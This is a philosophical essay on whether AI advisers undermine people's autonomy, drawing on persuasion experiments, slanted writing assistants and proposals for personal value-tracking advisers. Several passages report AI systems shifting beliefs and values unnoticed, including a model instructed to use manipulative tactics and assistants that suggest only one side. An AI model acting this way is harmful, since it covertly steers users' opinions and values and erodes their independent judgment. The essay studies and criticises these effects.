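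*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a trial in which researchers told participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Before and after, they asked participants whether they would choose an AI system or a human being to talk to about personal issues. The trial found that AI emotional support shifts people's preferences even when they did not choose it. On Christman's account, the next step would be to tell participants how the new preference came about and ask whether they reject it. On Mele's, it would be to find out whether the preference arose through their own assessment of the conversations or by a route that bypassed it, such as mere familiarity from talking to ChatGPT every day.

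The donated histories, some covering years, would suit a study of how reliance develops. A researcher could find the month in which someone stopped asking for options and began asking for decisions, show them the messages, and ask what was happening in their life at the time. The donors saw how their use had changed over the years, but researchers then asked about their reactions and plans, not how the habit had begun. One donor offered an explanation anyway: "I doubt myself a LOT". To judge whether that person's reliance developed in an acceptable way, a researcher would need to know whether the doubt preceded the chatbot use or developed alongside it.

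## Minds changed by accurate argument and by selective help

Chat records show which reasons people got from a chatbot, but not what they would have done with different ones. Persuasion experiments can vary the reasons while keeping the rest of the conversation much the same. In some, an AI system gives people accurate evidence against something they believe. In others, it helps them write, and its suggestions all favor one side. An adviser can do this without saying anything false, which makes slanted help harder to judge than lying. The experiments mostly measure beliefs and opinions, but nearly every decision depends on some of those.

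### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Many psychologists have held that evidence does little to change the minds of people who believe conspiracy theories, because the theories meet a need for control, certainty or belonging. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested another explanation, that believers had seldom seen evidence that addressed their own reasons. Participants described a theory they believed and what convinced them of it, and rated their belief from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the theory with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which was given their reasons and told to "very effectively persuade" them otherwise. The rest discussed an unrelated subject with the model. All participants knew they were talking to an AI system, and the conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average.

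Belief fell more among those who discussed their theory than among the rest, by 16.8 points in the first experiment and 12.3 in the second. The researchers asked the first group again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant rebound. Participants also became slightly less inclined to believe theories they had not discussed. In September 2026 the researchers corrected their samples to 748 and 1,346 people. In the corrected data archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, the fall is still about 20% and lasts two months. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

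These results did not show why the conversations worked. People might have deferred to a machine they thought was neutral, or given way to a patient and friendly listener. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed the possible causes one at a time in an experiment with 1,290 American believers.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
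| Original version | 10.9 |
| Participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Researchers presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI had instructions to keep its replies as short as possible | 13.8 |
| AI had instructions to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without evidence was clearly weaker than the original. In that version the model still described the theory as false, but it relied on stories and feelings. Its opening messages included a request to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims of 9/11, in 91% of cases. In a second experiment, with 903 people, a single message tailored to the person's reasons had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation.

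The experiment could detect only differences of about half the original effect or more, so a friendly manner or a neutral image may still help a little. The instruction to avoid evidence also removed several things at once, including citations and precise detail. But other findings support the same explanation. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the conversations also worked when people thought the AI was human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that chatbots reduce belief in health conspiracies despite, not because of, people knowing they are AI. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but even those with little trust moved about 11 points more than the control group.

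Reasons seem to matter most when people do not already have them, which would explain why this finding looks like the opposite of the experiments on moral advice. In those experiments, people accepted a bare recommendation as readily as one with reasons, but the reasons were obvious. By contrast, few people who doubt the moon landings know that the flag had a rod along its top edge to hold it out.

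### Why accurate argument passes all three tests

Leon, a hypothetical conspiracy believer, thinks the moon landings were faked because the flag appears to wave. A chatbot tells him that a rod held the flag out. He looks at the photographs again and sees the rod, and his belief drops from 80 to 40 out of 100.

On an endorsement account, Leon's change of mind is his own if he endorses how it came about. He wants to believe what the evidence supports, and he is glad to be corrected. The two-month follow-up suggests that most participants did not go back on the change after the conversation, though few can have examined it as carefully as Frankfurt would like.

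The 2026 experiment is unusually good evidence on reasons-responsiveness because the researchers could take the facts away and see what happened. We cannot tell from Owen's 493 approvals what he would have done with different facts. Without the facts, about a third of the effect remained, and part of that was probably drift, since belief also fell by 1.4 points among people who had only discussed things like cats and dogs. The evidence therefore made most of the difference on average, though some participants may not have been following it.

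Leon's history also looks acceptable. He considered the argument and could have rejected it, so nothing bypassed his capacity to assess his beliefs. Christman would ask whether Leon would reject the change if he knew how it came about. Participants who knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds changed them about as much as the others did. This only loosely matches Christman's test, because they learned it before their views changed, but it shows that the persuasion did not depend on secrecy.

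### When one adviser supplies nearly all the arguments

In the original version of the 2026 conversations, the AI made about 26 factual claims to each person. Nobody could check that many in a few minutes, and the experiment had no version in which the AI invented its evidence. So it shows that people respond to what looks like good evidence. They were also responding to the truth only if the AI was accurate, as the fact-check of the 2024 conversations suggests it was.

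One dependable conversation about the moon does Leon no harm, and he can follow it up elsewhere. But suppose it impresses him so much that he takes every question about a possible conspiracy to the same system. He comes to believe a rumour that a nearby factory has been hiding a chemical leak. The system has the official inspection reports, which are clean, and argues honestly and well that the rumour is false, but the factory has in fact been hiding a leak. Leon drops the belief for the same kind of reason as before, and his reasoning is no worse than it was.

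Leon's case resembles that of Owen's bank, where nothing outside the financial records affected the system's recommendation. Leon can still recognise a good reason, but he meets only the reasons available to the system. He is in a good position if he would still listen to a neighbour who works at the factory. But if he would put her story to the system and accept its answer, he will believe the truth about the leak only when that answer is correct.

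An endorsement theorist has no objection to this, since Leon is happy with his source. On a history-sensitive account, much depends on whether he chose the system after comparing it with others or just stopped asking anyone else. Reasons-responsiveness accounts give the clearest grounds for concern, because we can ask which facts would have reached him. Even so, everyone depends on other people for most of what they know, and a villager in 1900 with one newspaper was probably worse off than Leon. The problem grows with the number of subjects on which he hears from nobody else.

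### Writing assistants that lean one way

Unlike the AI in the conspiracy experiments, which argued openly against what people believed, writing assistants can influence people without seeming to argue. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in the posts, which 500 independent judges assessed, and the opinions the writers gave in a survey afterwards. Most participants did not notice the bias, and an experiment on another topic gave the same result, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023). Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded".

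Newer experiments have confirmed the effect. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in March 2026) describes two experiments in which a total of 2,582 people wrote about important social issues while an assistant offered slanted ways to finish their sentences. Their opinions moved towards the assistant's side, and again most of them were unaware of it. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, the slanted suggestions moved opinions more than ready-written arguments did, and they worked on people of all political leanings. The researchers warned some people, before or after they wrote, that the assistant was biased, but "their attitudes about the issues still shifted," Naaman told Scientific American.

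One explanation is that people come to believe what they have written. Another comes from *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of 19 interviews and 1,291 writing sessions with an opinionated assistant. The writers stopped searching their memories for ideas and instead judged and developed the ideas on the screen. They did not notice the assistant's influence. They felt in full control, and in a sense they were, because they could refuse any suggestion.

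Suppose Marta, a parent, is writing to her son's school about a plan to ban phones. There are five good reasons for the ban and five against. On her own, she would have remembered three of each. Her assistant suggests all five reasons in favour, accurately, and none against. She agrees with every sentence she accepts and signs a letter supporting the ban. She has learned two good reasons for the ban, but she has also left out reasons she already knew, including that her neighbour's daughter uses a phone to check her blood sugar.

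Marta's letter meets the endorsement condition. She approved of each sentence and of the whole, and would say that the letter expresses her view. If someone told her about the slant, she might well answer, correctly, that the reasons are still good. The failed warnings suggest that many people would keep their new opinion after learning of the slant.

On a reasons-responsiveness account, the answer depends on whether the assistant is part of the mechanism that produced Marta's opinion. Her own judgment is as good as ever, and she would take the girl's blood sugar seriously if anyone mentioned it. But she produced this letter by choosing among suggestions that would have been the same however strong the case against the ban had been. If the assistant had leaned the other way, she might have signed a letter opposing the ban. Jakesch and colleagues tested something similar by setting up some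 assistants to praise social media and others to criticise it. Not everyone changed sides, but opinions shifted in response to a setting unrelated to the merits of social media.

The implications of a history-sensitive account are less clear. Marta used her judgment on each suggestion, so Mele might find no bypassing. But if people come to believe things partly because they have written them, part of the change in her opinion bypassed her judgment of the reasons. Christman would want to know what she thinks after learning how the letter came about. A short warning after writing that the assistant was biased does not settle this, because writers still don't know what it left out. A better experiment would show them the missing reasons and ask whether they still held the opinion.

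Marta's assistant does not meet the conditions for manipulation-free counsel, which require an adviser to include reasons against its recommendation. But concealment may not explain the whole effect. Susser and colleagues count an influence as manipulative when it is hidden, yet people who received a warning also changed their opinions, even though the influence on them was less hidden than usual.

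### Manipulative tactics and changed minds

If manipulation explained most of AI's influence on people, conversations with more manipulative tactics should change more minds. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports Google DeepMind's test of this on its Gemini 3 Pro model, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants answered questions about public policies, investments or food supplements. Some talked to a model instructed to use manipulative tactics. Others talked to a model that had to argue for one side without inventing misinformation or deceiving anyone. A third group read cards that also favoured one side.

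In the conversations about policy, 30.3% of the replies from the model with manipulative instructions contained at least one manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% from the other model. Yet both models moved opinions on policy more than the cards did, with no significant difference between them. On investments, the manipulative instructions strengthened existing beliefs more often, but did not lead more people to change sides or stake money on their choice. On health, however, the model with manipulative instructions changed more people's preferences than the other model or the cards did, while the other model was less likely than the cards to strengthen a preference.

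People were less likely to move towards the model's side when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it cast others as villains or made them doubt their surroundings. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number they tested, so any one of them could be due to chance. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of 1,035 people's conversations with AI, also found that existing methods can detect manipulative tactics, but that the tactics they detect do not correspond to how far people's beliefs move.

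The model without manipulative instructions had a hidden goal and still used some manipulative tactics, so it is not a pure case of selective help. It is close enough, though, to show that someone checking a transcript for guilt trips and false urgency could miss most of the influence. Manipulation may wrong people even when it fails, as an unsuccessful lie does, but a one-sided adviser that avoids manipulation can have much the same effect on their beliefs.

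### Influence that wrongs people without a manipulator

Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that we should look for the wrong in what an influence does to people's autonomy, whether or not anyone manipulates them. In his example, Alice (not Mele's addiction specialist) opens her social network feed one evening and sees photographs of friends at parties. She begins to feel dissatisfied with staying at home, then sees an advertisement for concert tickets and buys two for a band she vaguely likes. The network's algorithm had learned that people like her tend to click on such advertisements after seeing such photographs, especially in the evening.

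It is hard to find anyone who manipulated her. Philosophers disagree about whether a company can have intentions, its employees may not have foreseen the effect on her, and few people would say the algorithm has intentions. Graff compares the company to a landlord whose neglected building collapses on the tenants. On his view, an influence is wrong if it predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and the influencer could have refrained, unless something outweighs the wrong. We can blame the influencer without proving that a particular person lost any autonomy, just as we can blame someone for exposing a tenant to asbestos without proving that it gave him cancer.

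Graff sets two conditions for an autonomous life, and a person can meet each to a greater or lesser degree:

1. **She can act for normative reasons.** A normative reason is a fact that really counts in favour of doing something, whereas a motivating reason is whatever she acts on. If she visits a dentist to cure her toothache, but the dentist bribed his way through dental school, her motivating reason is not a good one.
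2. **Her reasons cohere with her commitments, projects and plans.** Several courses of action often have enough reasons behind them, and she makes her life her own partly by choosing among them in line with what she has decided to care about.

Alice had decided to spend her evenings learning French. Suppose the network explained that it showed her the concert advertisement because she seemed to want livelier evenings, and she agreed that she did. She would then be acting for a real reason, but might still be drifting away from her French. Graff does not think one concert matters much. The danger is that the algorithm shows her such advertisements night after night, when she is in the same mood, until she has abandoned a plan she never decided to give up.

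Graff's conditions only partly explain what is wrong in Marta's case. The reasons in her letter are genuine, and they fit her plans well enough unless she has a commitment that conflicts with the ban. Graff lists misleading framing as one way to undermine the first condition, and a one-sided selection of truths might qualify. If it does, the condition has to cover the reasons she never encountered as well as the ones she acted on.

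Thomas Nys and Bart Engelen object that theories like Graff's assume people would have acted autonomously without the influence, although accident and mood often steer us anyway. Graff replies that autonomy comes in degrees and that his argument only requires a social network to make things substantially worse. The reply is reasonable but depends on evidence about how much worse, and he admits that some of that evidence, such as the research on social media and self-esteem, is inconclusive.

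A second difficulty is that the coherence condition seems to favour Alice's earlier plans over what she later discovers about herself. The concert might show her that she never much wanted to learn French. Graff allows commitments to change with experience, and asks Alice either to keep a commitment or to knowingly revoke it. That is a fair standard for Alice, but the company cannot tell from her clicks whether she is keeping her commitment or knowingly revoking it.

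His argument also applies less directly to AI advisers than to feeds. Alice didn't ask for the advertisement, whereas people usually ask a chatbot for its recommendation. An adviser that knew about the French could remind her of it. The argument would apply if developers trained the adviser, as they train the feed, on whatever kept her coming back.

### Advisers that work by asking questions

In *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, Koralus (2025) thinks people will need AI advisers because modern life contains more choices than anyone can handle, but he fears that an adviser that frames every choice will become "autocomplete for life". He criticises the idea that AI should improve people's lives by nudging them, as employers do when they enrol staff in a pension unless they opt out.

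The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a leading defender of nudges, argues that they are inevitable because every choice is framed in some way. Koralus answers that many choices come out roughly the same however they are framed, and that some researchers find no remaining evidence that nudging works once they correct for the tendency to publish only positive results. He also thinks Sunstein stretches the word "nudge" to cover influences that nobody designed. A full moon may influence a marriage proposal without being designed to, and the unplanned layouts of old cities do not make urban planning inevitable.

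Koralus adds that AI would make nudging harder to oppose. People can argue in public about a warning on a fizzy drink because everyone sees the same one, but they have no shared experience to complain about if an AI system frames each person's choices differently. An adviser that filters every decision through one fixed picture of the world would also give people fewer chances to find out that the picture is wrong.

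Koralus's alternative starts from the ancient contrast between rhetoric and philosophy. He describes rhetoric as the art of changing people's views for some purpose, whether or not the change brings them closer to the truth. A philosopher can change someone's view by asking a question. Suppose you think knowledge is justified true belief, and someone asks whether a man knows the time if he reads it from a stopped clock that happens to be right. Most people conclude that he doesn't, and so give up the definition. Koralus says the new view is theirs wherever the question came from, because they used their own judgment to change their minds.

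He calls the goal of this process erotetic equilibrium, from the Greek for questioning. A judgment is in equilibrium if the person would still hold it after considering any of an appropriate range of questions. She need not actually consider them all. Someone in a hurry who orders fish from a good restaurant nearby would probably make the same choice after long thought. If the delivery app shows her what is most popular, she may make a choice out of fear of missing out that she would abandon after a moment's reflection.

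This identifies the fault in Marta's letter better than Graff's conditions do. She would hesitate if someone asked about children who need their phones for medical reasons, so her support for the ban is not in equilibrium, although she is satisfied with it. Leon, however, would keep his belief about the flag after almost any question a sensible person might ask.

Koralus's model for an AI adviser is a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that a student has faced the main questions on a subject and leaves her to answer them. But questions can steer too. Joan may reach a different decision about selling the boat depending on whether the tutor first asks what her father would think or what she would do with the money. Koralus accepts that a sophist can look like a philosopher, and that the tutor's own opinion guides which questions come up. He therefore requires that the adviser aim at equilibrium.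 This makes the verdict depend on the adviser's aims, which users cannot easily inspect and which Graff tried to leave out of the account.

His treatment of the conspiracy dialogues raises a similar problem. He cites them as an early sign that AI can change people's views on a wide range of subjects without undermining their autonomy. Yet the model in those dialogues was instructed to persuade, so by his own description it was a rhetorician. The version instructed only to inform supports his argument better, and it worked about as well. Its success also suggests a weakness in the tutor model. Leon needed to hear about the rod, and a tutor who only asked him whether anything else could hold up a flag might have left him stuck for hours.

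Koralus has a partial reply, since he wants the adviser to reach equilibrium with as little effort from the user as possible and does not think people must question everything. Ruth, comparing pensions, would reasonably want an answer. One question about who might need a phone at school would have been enough for Marta.

### Every adviser has to select

A defender of Marta's assistant could say that all help is selective, and that it would be odd to accept selective help from a friend but object to it from a machine. A solicitor mentions three clauses of a forty-page lease, and a friend recommends two films out of thousands. The Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* points out that people have always lived within systems that narrow their choices, and that some narrowing prevents paralysis.

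This shows that selecting cannot be wrong in itself, but not that all ways of selecting are equally good. The solicitor chooses the clauses most likely to cost her client money, and she would choose different ones for a different lease. Marta's assistant, however, would have offered the same side of the argument whatever the facts about phones. The essay expresses more concern about tools that generate the options people choose from, because they leave the choice intact but weaken the practice of deliberating. This concern fits the case of the writers who stopped searching their own memories.

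People also accept one-sided help from other people, such as a union representative or a sister with strong views about phones. Marta has had years to learn how much to discount her sister's advice, and she can hear the other side from her husband. The experiments with warnings suggest that a slanted assistant's advice is harder to discount. But they did not test whether a warning works better when the slanted suggestions come from a person, so the difference may be smaller than it looks.

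Marta's letter is also one of many. Normally, parents would think of different reasons and bring them to the school's meeting, where somebody would mention the girl with diabetes. If most of them had written with the same assistant, the school might receive forty letters giving the same five reasons, each from a parent who sincerely agreed with them. Marta could guard against this by asking the assistant for the best case against the ban before she signed, if it would give her one, or by talking to her neighbour.

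## A personal AI adviser that shapes values over years

Marta could have checked her letter against what she already cared about, if someone had reminded her of the girl with diabetes. That check becomes less reliable the longer a person uses an adviser, because the adviser may change what that person cares about. Clara's values changed over six months of conversations that had no particular aim. Some philosophers propose advisers whose whole purpose is to help people change in a direction they have chosen.

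Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, gives a detailed design for one. An adviser with a built-in creed, such as Calvinism or utilitarianism, would offer a user who had come to disagree with it the same arguments on day one thousand as on day one. Lang's adviser starts from the user's own values. Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, had already suggested training a language model on what a person has written, so that it could infer her values and allow for changes in them. Lang's version works in four steps:

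1. It gathers information about the user from questionnaires and interviews, and from records such as her purchases and search history. Relying on testimony alone would leave it open to her self-deception, and records alone are hard to interpret.
2. It builds two models. The "digital duplicate" represents her as she is, and the "aspirational self" represents the person she wants to become.
3. When she asks a question, it compares the models and gives the answer it predicts is most likely to narrow the gap between them.
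4. It revises both models as she changes.

In Lang's example, the user asks whether to eat a meat dish that a generous homestay host has offered her. If her aspirational self is a strict vegetarian, the adviser will presumably suggest declining. If she only wants to be more thoughtful about what she consumes, accepting the dish out of respect for her host might bring her closer to that goal. The aspirational self also includes how she wants to change. For example, someone may want to lose 20 pounds, but not in a month. The adviser tells her what it thinks she would tell herself if she were more like the person she wishes she were, without ever telling her that eating meat is wrong.

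### The Anchoring Problem

Suppose the adviser reminds a user that she wants to be a vegetarian, and she replies that this doesn't sound like her. The adviser's models of her may be wrong, or she may have changed. She may also still hold the value and be disowning it because she wants a meat stew, which would be akrasia, or weakness of will. Saying she never cared about vegetarianism would suggest an error in the models, and saying she no longer cares would suggest a change. But she could also say either as an excuse, and believe it.

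An adviser "drops anchor" if it holds to the values the user began with, whatever she says now. It may then hold her to values she has outgrown. An adviser "chases the horizon" if it adopts whatever values she currently professes, and it may then help her explain away every lapse. Lang calls the difficulty of choosing between these approaches the Anchoring Problem. In one of his hard cases, a utilitarian gives up the theory after his adviser's recommendations prove too demanding. He may have learned something about morality or found an excuse, and the conversation could sound the same either way.

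People who train AI systems on human preferences face a similar problem. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes participants who, in later sessions, based their judgments on fewer features of each case. They might have grown careless or worked out what mattered to them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that systems that align people strongly to their past preferences could anchor them to obsolete values and slow moral change in society. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of online posts, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. The Anchoring Problem is hard because an adviser that guards against one of these errors becomes more likely to make the other.

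### Helen's five years

Helen, an invented user, is a nurse in the town where she grew up and runs a Saturday lunch club for pensioners. In the first year, she tells her adviser that she wants her family and neighbours to be able to rely on her, and that she would hate a life built around a career. The adviser meets the five conditions for manipulation-free advice, and she enjoys talking to it most evenings.

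| Year | What Helen does | Endorsement | Reasons-responsiveness | History-sensitive accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cuts the club to alternate Saturdays because she is exhausted | Hers | Hers, if she would reopen it for members with nowhere else to eat | Hers: her existing values support the change |
| 2 | Takes a management course and discovers that she loves running a ward | Hers | Hers: she has learned something about her talents | Hers: she tried the work and judged it for herself |
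| 3 | Gives up the club | Hers | Unclear: she no longer hears how the members are | Divided |
| 4 | Takes a job 200 miles from her mother | Hers | Hers, if her mother's illness would have stopped her | Divided |
| 5 | Works six days a week, goes home at Christmas and thinks she used to hide behind other people's needs | Hers | Depends on the standard | Divided |

On the endorsement account, every step is autonomous because only Helen's attitudes at the time count. In year one she would have refused the later life, but an endorsement theorist can treat that as a fact about what she used to want. Bratman's emphasis on plans doesn't help much, since each of her plans grew sensibly out of the one before. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) proposes recommender systems that aim at users' long-term endorsement instead of short-term engagement. This would be an improvement, but an adviser could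 meet that target by helping Helen stay at home contentedly or leave contentedly, or by moving her towards whichever life it could more easily make her content with.

On a reasons-responsiveness account, it matters whether Helen's new values respond to reasons. In year two they clearly do. By year four she talks to the adviser mostly about work, so even if it weighs every reason fairly, most of the reasons it hears about concern work. It doesn't know that her mother has stopped going out. In year five someone might tell Helen this, and she might see it as a reason to telephone but no longer as a reason to move back. Many ambitious people share that pattern, so an observer could easily understand it, and she would pass Fischer and Ravizza's test. On Wolf's more demanding view, it matters whether Helen has lost sight of something valuable or has finally seen something she used to miss. Two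 people who disagree about the value of careers could therefore disagree about whether she governs herself.

The history-sensitive accounts disagree about Helen from year three on, much as they did about Clara. Mele's conditions and Christman's later test largely favour Helen, who used her own judgment throughout and accepts the result. On Christman's 1991 test, the answer again depends on when one asks, and the difference between asking early and asking late is greater over Helen's five years than over Clara's six months. The records of Helen's adviser would not settle the matter, because she would never be among the users *Who's in Charge?* looked for, who came back to say that values they had adopted "didn't sit right".

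### How far conversation moves values

There is some evidence that conversations without an agenda can move people in Helen's direction. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas that set personal interests against social ones. Some first discussed a dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to support their reasoning without recommending a decision or advocating any values. The rest read a fixed set of AI-written considerations. In a questionnaire immediately afterwards, the chatbot users prioritized personal over social values more than the readers did, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. Most of the shift came from "self-enhancement" values, such as achievement and power, while the chatbot users' stated concern for others hardly fell.

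The difference had disappeared by the next dilemma, which everyone tackled without AI. The conversations also took a few minutes longer than reading, so the extra thinking time may explain part of the effect. Even if such shifts always fade, they might still contribute to a change like Helen's over five years, because people can act on them first. Someone who signs up for a course on the evening of a conversation is still on the course after the shift has faded, and the course may change her more lastingly.

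A chatbot with an aim can have longer-lasting effects. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate the wrongness of acts such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. A chatbot then tried to make some of their judgments stricter or more lenient. The changes lasted at least two weeks, while judgments that participants had not discussed with it stayed the same. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, which suggests that they didn't notice its purpose, though nobody asked them directly. The comparison with the thinking partners is loose, because these participants judged the same acts again, while those who used the thinking partners faced new dilemmas. Lang's adviser falls between the thinking partners and this chatbot, since it has an aim but the user sets it.

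In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. One version had their answers to a long questionnaire, another had a record of their earlier conversations, and a third had neither. With all three, people came to feel closer to the chatbot and more willing to take its advice over the five days. Repeated contact mattered more than personalisation, which made no difference to closeness and at first made people less receptive to the advice.

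People who used the version with memory, or the one with no personalisation, became less comfortable asking other people for advice. Those whose chatbot had the questionnaire remained as comfortable as before asking friends and experts. Every participant talked to an AI system, so we can't tell how much of the drop the conversations caused. If the result holds up, it matters for Helen, because her mother and her old colleagues are the people most likely to say that she has changed. Lang's adviser would have both a questionnaire and a memory, a combination this study did not test.

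### Parents, spouses and novels

Helen's refusal in year one may not deserve much weight, because she had never run anything. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in 2014 that some experiences are transformative. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger 2026) explains that a person learns what it is like to be a parent only by becoming one, so she can't know beforehand how much she will value it. This is epistemic transformation. Becoming a parent may also change what she values, for example from parties to evenings at home, and this is personal transformation. Under decision theory, people should choose the option with the highest expected value, but here they don't know the value and can't say whether to measure it by their present or future preferences.

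Villiger thinks that even a well-informed adviser would face a dilemma in trying to fill the gap. It can predict how Helen would value a career from the experience of similar people, but then the values are theirs. Or it can extrapolate from her own record, but that record concerns other things. In year one, her aspirational self could not include what only running a ward would teach her. Even a perfect forecast of her future values would not settle how much weight she ought to give them now. Some developers let people talk to a simulation of their future selves. Villiger doubts that this would do more to make Helen's future self less alien to her than talking to a real person who was once like her and took the job.

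New parents were also McKenna's example of people who change radically but still make their own decisions. Ordinary influences can be as gradual as Helen's adviser. Couples change each other's tastes and politics over decades, and a novel may leave a reader unable to admire what she once did. If Helen's values are not her own because conversation changed them a little at a time, then neither are the values of most married people.

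Helen's adviser differs from a husband, a friend or a novelist, though. It is always willing to discuss whatever she wants, and it has no life of its own by which she could judge it. A husband changes too, and his wife can see whether his values have made him happy. A friend gets bored with Helen's rota and asks after her mother. A novelist can't adjust the next chapter to her reaction. None of the three accounts counts these differences as defects in themselves. They matter because they affect which reasons reach her and how easily she could notice which way she is changing.

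*Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests limiting how much and how fast a system may shift a person's preferences, relative to how they would have developed under some baseline. Suppose we could score how important work is to Helen out of 100, and the score rose by ten points a year with the adviser but would have risen by two without it. The adviser would be adding eight points a year, so a limit of ten extra points a year would never stop it, while a limit of twenty extra points in total would stop it during the third year. But nobody can observe how Helen would have changed without the adviser, and the limit would restrict a change she has good reason to make as strictly as one she drifts into.

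### Co-reasoning

Lang's own solution is co-reasoning, a continuing dialogue in which the adviser and the user owe each other reasons. The adviser contributes its record of the user's behaviour over the years, and she contributes what only she knows about her life and feelings. If she disowns vegetarianism at the homestay, the adviser might ask whether she ever believed in it, what she felt when it suggested declining the stew, and whether she has kept to her diet when doing so was equally hard. The adviser presumes that she still holds a value unless something has changed, and it expects a fuller explanation for a sudden, major change than for a small one. It can't overrule her and can only decline to revise its models until the conversation supports a revision.

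Lang takes the signs of weakness of will from the philosopher Agnes Callard. A visitor with one day in a town may have to choose between a hike and a concert, but she can value both without conflict. A vegetarian tempted by meat has a deeper conflict, because from the point of view she endorses, the taste of meat shouldn't count at all. Callard thinks weakness of will occurs only in conflicts like this. Lang's adviser supports the endorsed point of view by default, but allows that the other may reflect a better value that the person has not yet accepted. Huckleberry Finn, for example, helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong. Guilt about a lapse suggests weakness of will, whereas feeling estranged from the old ideal suggests that the person's values have really changed.

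On an endorsement account, these questions are useful because they distinguish a woman who has changed her mind about meat from one who is ashamed of eating it. But an endorsement theorist may object that Helen shouldn't have to convince anyone. If she is wholehearted about her career now, her earlier commitments have no authority over her, and an adviser that keeps her old aspirations until she explains herself treats them as if they did.

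Co-reasoning comes closer to what a reasons-responsiveness account requires, because both parties have to answer objections. However, Lang asks the user to justify only her claim that her values have changed, not the new values themselves. In year five Helen could easily show that she cares more about her work than about the lunch club. That would settle what the adviser should put in its models, but not whether she had good reason to change.

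The history-sensitive accounts reveal a more practical weakness. Because Lang's adviser asks least about small changes, it would question Helen only lightly each year, even though her values changed enormously overall. Lang recognises that values can shift too subtly for anyone to notice until some event exposes the change. His design could cope with this if the adviser compared Helen's values each year with those she held in year one, as well as with those she held the year before. In year three it could remind her that she once said she would hate a life built around a career, and ask whether that was still true. She could answer that it wasn't, so this would not be dropping anchor, but she would have a chance to object to the whole direction while she still had many of her old values.

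Lang also discusses the Interference Problem, in which an adviser's description of someone may become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppose the adviser honestly but mistakenly tells Helen in year two that she seems to want recognition. She believes it, starts seeking recognition, and comes to want it. Her new value would then have begun with a mistake about herself, and Mele would ask whether she ever assessed that value. Lang would have the adviser default to formal text and minimally slanted statements of fact, and let users choose a more forceful style. But the people he considers most at risk, who are impressionable and isolated, are probably the worst placed to make that choice.

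### Who controls the adviser

Helen's adviser is assumed to be honest, but somebody owns it. In *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), Matthieu Queloz criticises Lang's proposal from the standpoint of the "liberalism of fear", a tradition associated with the political theorist Judith Shklar that puts preventing the worst evils before achieving the greatest good. He fears that powerful people will use personal advisers to manipulate their users. He also doubts that co-reasoning is a discussion between equals. The adviser could tell a user that she had felt differently on 132 earlier occasions and that her present view is an outlier, and she would find this hard to resist even if it was wrong.

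Queloz also worries that, even if nobody manipulates anyone, personal advisers may help domination persist by turning injustices into challenges for individual self-improvement. When Helen was exhausted in year one, her adviser helped her cut down her commitments. If the hospital had left her ward short of nurses for years, a colleague might have suggested that they complain together. Queloz proposes three constraints: preventing domination should take priority over helping people reach their aspirations, the public should be able to contest the norms the advisers follow, and advisers should recognise civic burdens that no one can personalise away.

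Lang (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, replies that a genuine personal adviser would take in information only from its user once the two are paired, so outsiders could not steer it except through the developers' choice of basic assumptions, such as a theory of how values change, which the developers could disclose. On recall, he argues that strong evidence ought to be hard to resist. If thirty close friends and relatives all told Helen that her present view was out of character, she should take that seriously. He thinks an adviser would expand the political awareness of a user with political aspirations. He accepts that preventing domination takes priority and supports public contestability, with reservations about how far democratic control should go. But he says an adviser that pushed civic beliefs on its user would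 no longer be personal.

The reply about outsiders describes how an adviser should work, but Lang admits that checking whether a company has complied is a separate and difficult matter. On a common view of domination, a company that could change Helen's adviser at will has power over her even if it never does so. Lang also suggests, citing Koralus, that many separate advisers are less dangerous than one central system, but a million advisers that depend on one company are not very separate. The comparison with friends is also weaker than it looks, because thirty friends would each report what they had seen themselves, whereas one system chose and classified all 132 occasions. Those occasions also show what Helen used to feel, so the first sign of a genuine change will always look like an outlier.

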